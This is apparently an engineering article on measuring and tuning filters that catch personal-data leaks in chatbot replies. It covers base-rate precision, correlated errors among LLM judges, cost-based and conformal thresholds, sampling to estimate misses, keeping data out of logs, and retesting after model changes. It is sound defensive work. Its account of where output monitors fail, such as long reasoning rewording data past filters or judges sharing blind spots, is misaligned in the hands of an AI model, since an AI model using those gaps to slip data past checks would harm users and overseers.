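Ahrend and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning rewords personal data in ways that filters miss. The scoring may also be responsible. Card numbers have a weight of 9 out of a total of 37, so they make up 24% of each score. In the main leak test, DeepSeek-R1 revealed a card number in one reasoning run out of 100, and Claude Opus in none. The filter test appears to have used the same replies. If so, about a quarter of the score for each of those two models depended on one example or none.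 The weighting can't explain all of the judge's poor result, because the judge's unweighted recall also fell from nearly 100% on Llama to 52% on DeepSeek-R1.

A filter's test results apply only to the model that wrote the test replies. A developer who chose the Opus judge for its results on Llama and then switched the chatbot to DeepSeek-R1 would have gone from having the best filter to having one of the worst.

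### When most flags are wrong

Suppose a chatbot writes one million replies, of which 1,000 contain a real leak. The filter has 96% recall and a false-alarm rate of 1%, meaning that it flags 1% of harmless replies. It flags 960 leaks and 9,990 harmless replies, so only 960 of 10,950 flags, about 9%, are right. In general,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of replies that contain a leak, R is recall and F is the false-alarm rate. On a test set in which half the replies contain leaks, the same filter would have a precision of 99%. Precision from such a test set therefore reveals almost nothing about precision in use.

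Reviewing 10,950 flags would take a person 91 hours at 30 seconds each. A second automatic check can reduce the number of flags to review. Suppose it also has 96% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, and the filter acts only if both checks flag the reply.

| | Leaks flagged | Harmless replies flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 960 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Both checks, independent errors | 922 | 100 | 90% |
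| Both checks, second repeats half of the false alarms | 922 | 4,995 | 16% |

The second row is based on the assumption that a harmless reply wrongly flagged by the first check is no more likely than any other harmless reply to be wrongly flagged by the second, and that misses are independent in the same way. In practice, both checks may well mistake a part number for a phone number.

Language models are especially likely to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between related models and between more accurate ones, so choosing a more accurate second model may not make its errors more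 independent. A different kind of check, such as a checksum or a list of known keys, is safer. The developer should also measure the second check's false-alarm rate on replies that the first has wrongly flagged, since those are the ones it will have to judge.

### Setting a threshold from costs

Low precision matters less if a false alarm is cheap. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general principle, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. If a reply has probability p of containing a leak, releasing it costs p × C_miss on average, and filtering it costs (1 − p) × C_false. Filtering is cheaper when p is above

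t = C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses the same formula for computer security alerts. The table applies the formula to four kinds of reply, using invented costs.

| Content and action | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude remark, reply blocked | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Home phone number, masked | 1 | 50 | 2% |
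| Live API key, reply blocked | 10 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Weapons instructions, reply blocked | 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.001% |

Masking text that isn't a phone number does little harm, so the threshold for phone numbers can be low. A leaked key can expose a whole database, although a company that can revoke keys within minutes could give a missed key less weight in the formula. For weapons instructions, the formula gives a threshold so low that no classifier's scores are reliable there, and blocking at that level would stop most chemistry lessons. It makes more sense to use a very low threshold to send replies to a stronger check, as in Anthropic's cascade, which ended up flagging only 0.05% of requests.

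*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) adds a loss for review and treats how much worse a miss is than a false alarm as a management decision. If reviewing a possible phone number has a loss of 0.2 on the same scale, review is better than release when 50p > 0.2, and better than masking when 1 − p > 0.2. The filter should then release replies when p is below 0.4%, mask the number when p is above 80%, and send everything in between for review.

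A filter's threshold should depend as much on what happens to flagged answers as on what they contain. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that predicts which answers from a clinical assistant users will reject. At a strict setting suitable for withholding answers, users did reject 88% of the answers it flagged. At looser settings suitable for showing a warning, it caught 94% to 99% of the answers users rejected.

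The formula works only if the scores are calibrated, so that about 2% of the replies scored at 2% really contain a leak. Leaks are more common in a test set full of planted ones than in real use, so the developer has to correct for their real frequency. When scores aren't calibrated, the developer can try many thresholds on labelled data and keep the one whose errors do the least total harm. scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* does this for bank loans, where a miss costs five times as much as a false alarm. The formula gives a threshold of 1/6, or about 17%, but the search gave 3%. On separate test data, the total cost was 143 at that threshold, compared with 209 at the default of 50%. The search must use data that the classifier wasn't trained on, or the threshold will suit examples that the classifier has already learned.

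### Setting a threshold from false alarms

Companies often find it hard to estimate the cost of a leak and easier to decide how many harmless replies the filter may disturb. They can then choose the lowest threshold that stays within that limit. When Hsu and Berlin raised their limit from 0.1% to 0.5% of conversations, their detector's recall rose from 90% to 99% for phone numbers and from 85% to 95% for tax numbers on one benchmark. Limits for separate categories add up, so twelve categories at 0.1% each could disturb up to 1.2% of conversations.

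Flags on ordinary traffic have to be labelled before they can be counted as false alarms, because some of them are correct. Phone numbers appeared in 0.41% of the real chats in that study, so a 0.1% limit on all flags would have made the detector miss most of them.

Each category of harm needs its own threshold because the same score can mean different things in different categories. In one version of *PGuard*, the thresholds for replies range from 12% to 82% across 29 categories, and prompts have a separate set of thresholds.

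Some classifiers give too few different scores for fine adjustment. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 to score emails for phishing, and it used only 11 values. A threshold chosen in the usual way for 1% false alarms produced 4%. The researchers then used a stricter rule based on n harmless examples:

p = (1 + number of harmless examples that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

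With 2,000 harmless examples and a limit of 1%, the rule flags an email only if at most 19 of the examples score as high as the email or higher. Claude's false alarm rate fell to 0.8%, and its recall fell from 94% to 88%. GPT-4o, which used ten score values, had its recall fall from 89% to 56%. The rule keeps the expected false alarm rate within the limit, but only if future harmless text resembles the examples.

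### Estimating the leaks nobody sees

In the trial without enforcement, reviewers check whether the filter's flags are correct. This measures its precision, but reviewers who see only flagged replies can't find the problems it missed.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) show in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that overall accuracy can be misleading. Their keyword filter correctly classified nearly 95% of 1.7 million online comments but found only 33% of the about 100,000 toxic ones.

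To estimate the misses, someone has to label a random sample of unflagged text. If p is the share of unflagged items that are misses, estimating p to within 20% of its true value with 95% confidence takes about 96 × (1 − p)/p labels. In the comments, p was 4.1%, so about 2,250 labels were enough. In the example with a million replies, the filter misses 40 leaks among 989,050 unflagged replies, so the formula gives 2.4 million labels, more than there are replies.

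Wei and colleagues recommend stratified sampling of the unflagged items. A classifier scores the items and sorts them by score into equal-sized groups. People label a few items from each group, then do most of the remaining labelling in the groups with the most mixed results. In their tests, this reduced the labelling needed by up to half. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the results, because people decide the final labels.

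A simplified version with two groups shows what remains uncertain:

| Unflagged replies | Number | Labelled | Leaks found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 1,000 | 3 | 30 |
| All others | 979,050 | 3,000 | 0 | 0, but possibly up to 979 |

The best estimate of recall is 960/990, or 97%. But finding no leaks in 3,000 replies only shows, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 3 in 3,000. Even if the estimate of 30 misses is exact, recall could be as low as 49%. Ruling out more than 40 misses in the second group would require labelling about 73,000 replies and finding no leaks. Planted strings are therefore still needed, and a different detector should sort the replies, because a filter gives low scores to the leaks it can't recognise.

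### Keeping the data out of the logs

Audit records don't need to contain the personal data itself. To find out whether the same phone number keeps leaking, the company can store a keyed hash of it. AWS recommends passing audit logs through the same filter as replies. This removes what the filter can detect, but a phone number it missed in the reply will probably be missed again in the log. The safest default is not to log the text of replies at all.

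The labelled sample is a bigger risk because it collects many real leaks in one place. It should be stored separately, with restricted access and a deletion date. The developer can use it for longer by replacing each real item with an invented one in the same format.

A language model used as a judge can create further copies of leaked data unless it returns only a verdict. During development, Ahrend and colleagues found that their judge tended to repeat its instructions and write too much, so they forbade repetition and required a fixed output format. Even so, their instructions for Claude Opus included an example that returned the whole reply when the judge found no leak. A leak that the judge missed could then appear in its output and then in its log.

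After a test, the developer can also search every log, error report and backup for the planted strings. Each match shows a place where real data would end up.

### Monitoring and retesting

Once the filter is acting on replies, the developer can compare its daily flags with the rate during the trial. At a rate of 1.1%, 10,000 replies a day should produce about 110 flags, plus or minus 20. A day with 160 flags may mean an attack or a new kind of document, and only 20 flags may mean a detector has stopped working. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) uses a similar baseline to monitor safety classifiers and allows for uncertainty in the baseline. The developer can also send a few planted strings through the live system every day to test both the detector and the parts around it, such as time-outs.

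| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New main model | Recall on planted strings, and every threshold |
| New version of the detector | Every threshold |
| New documents, tools, languages or users | False alarms on a fresh sample, and recall in any new language |
| New policy | Everything, after relabelling the sample |
| New chunk size, buffer or time-out | Planted strings in the complete system, some of them split between chunks |

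Retraining a detector usually changes its scores, so an old threshold no longer gives the same false-alarm rate. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six models that decide when an assistant should offer help. The thresholds that gave each model a 2% false-alarm rate differed more than threefold, and one model's F1 dropped by 28 points when it ran with another's threshold. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, proposes converting each new version's scores to a fixed scale of false-alarm rates, so that existing thresholds continue to give the same rates. In Berlin's test, the actual rate differed from a nominal 0.1% by at most 2.3% of that value. The conversion does not preserve recall, so each new version's recall still needs testing.

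A threshold that works on one set of tasks can flag too many legitimate replies on another, even if the software stays the same. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a check on AI agents flagged none of the 192 legitimate replies used to set its threshold for either of two models. On new legitimate tasks, it flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. A vendor can also update a hosted detector without its customers noticing, so it's worth running a fixed set of test replies every week and comparing the scores.
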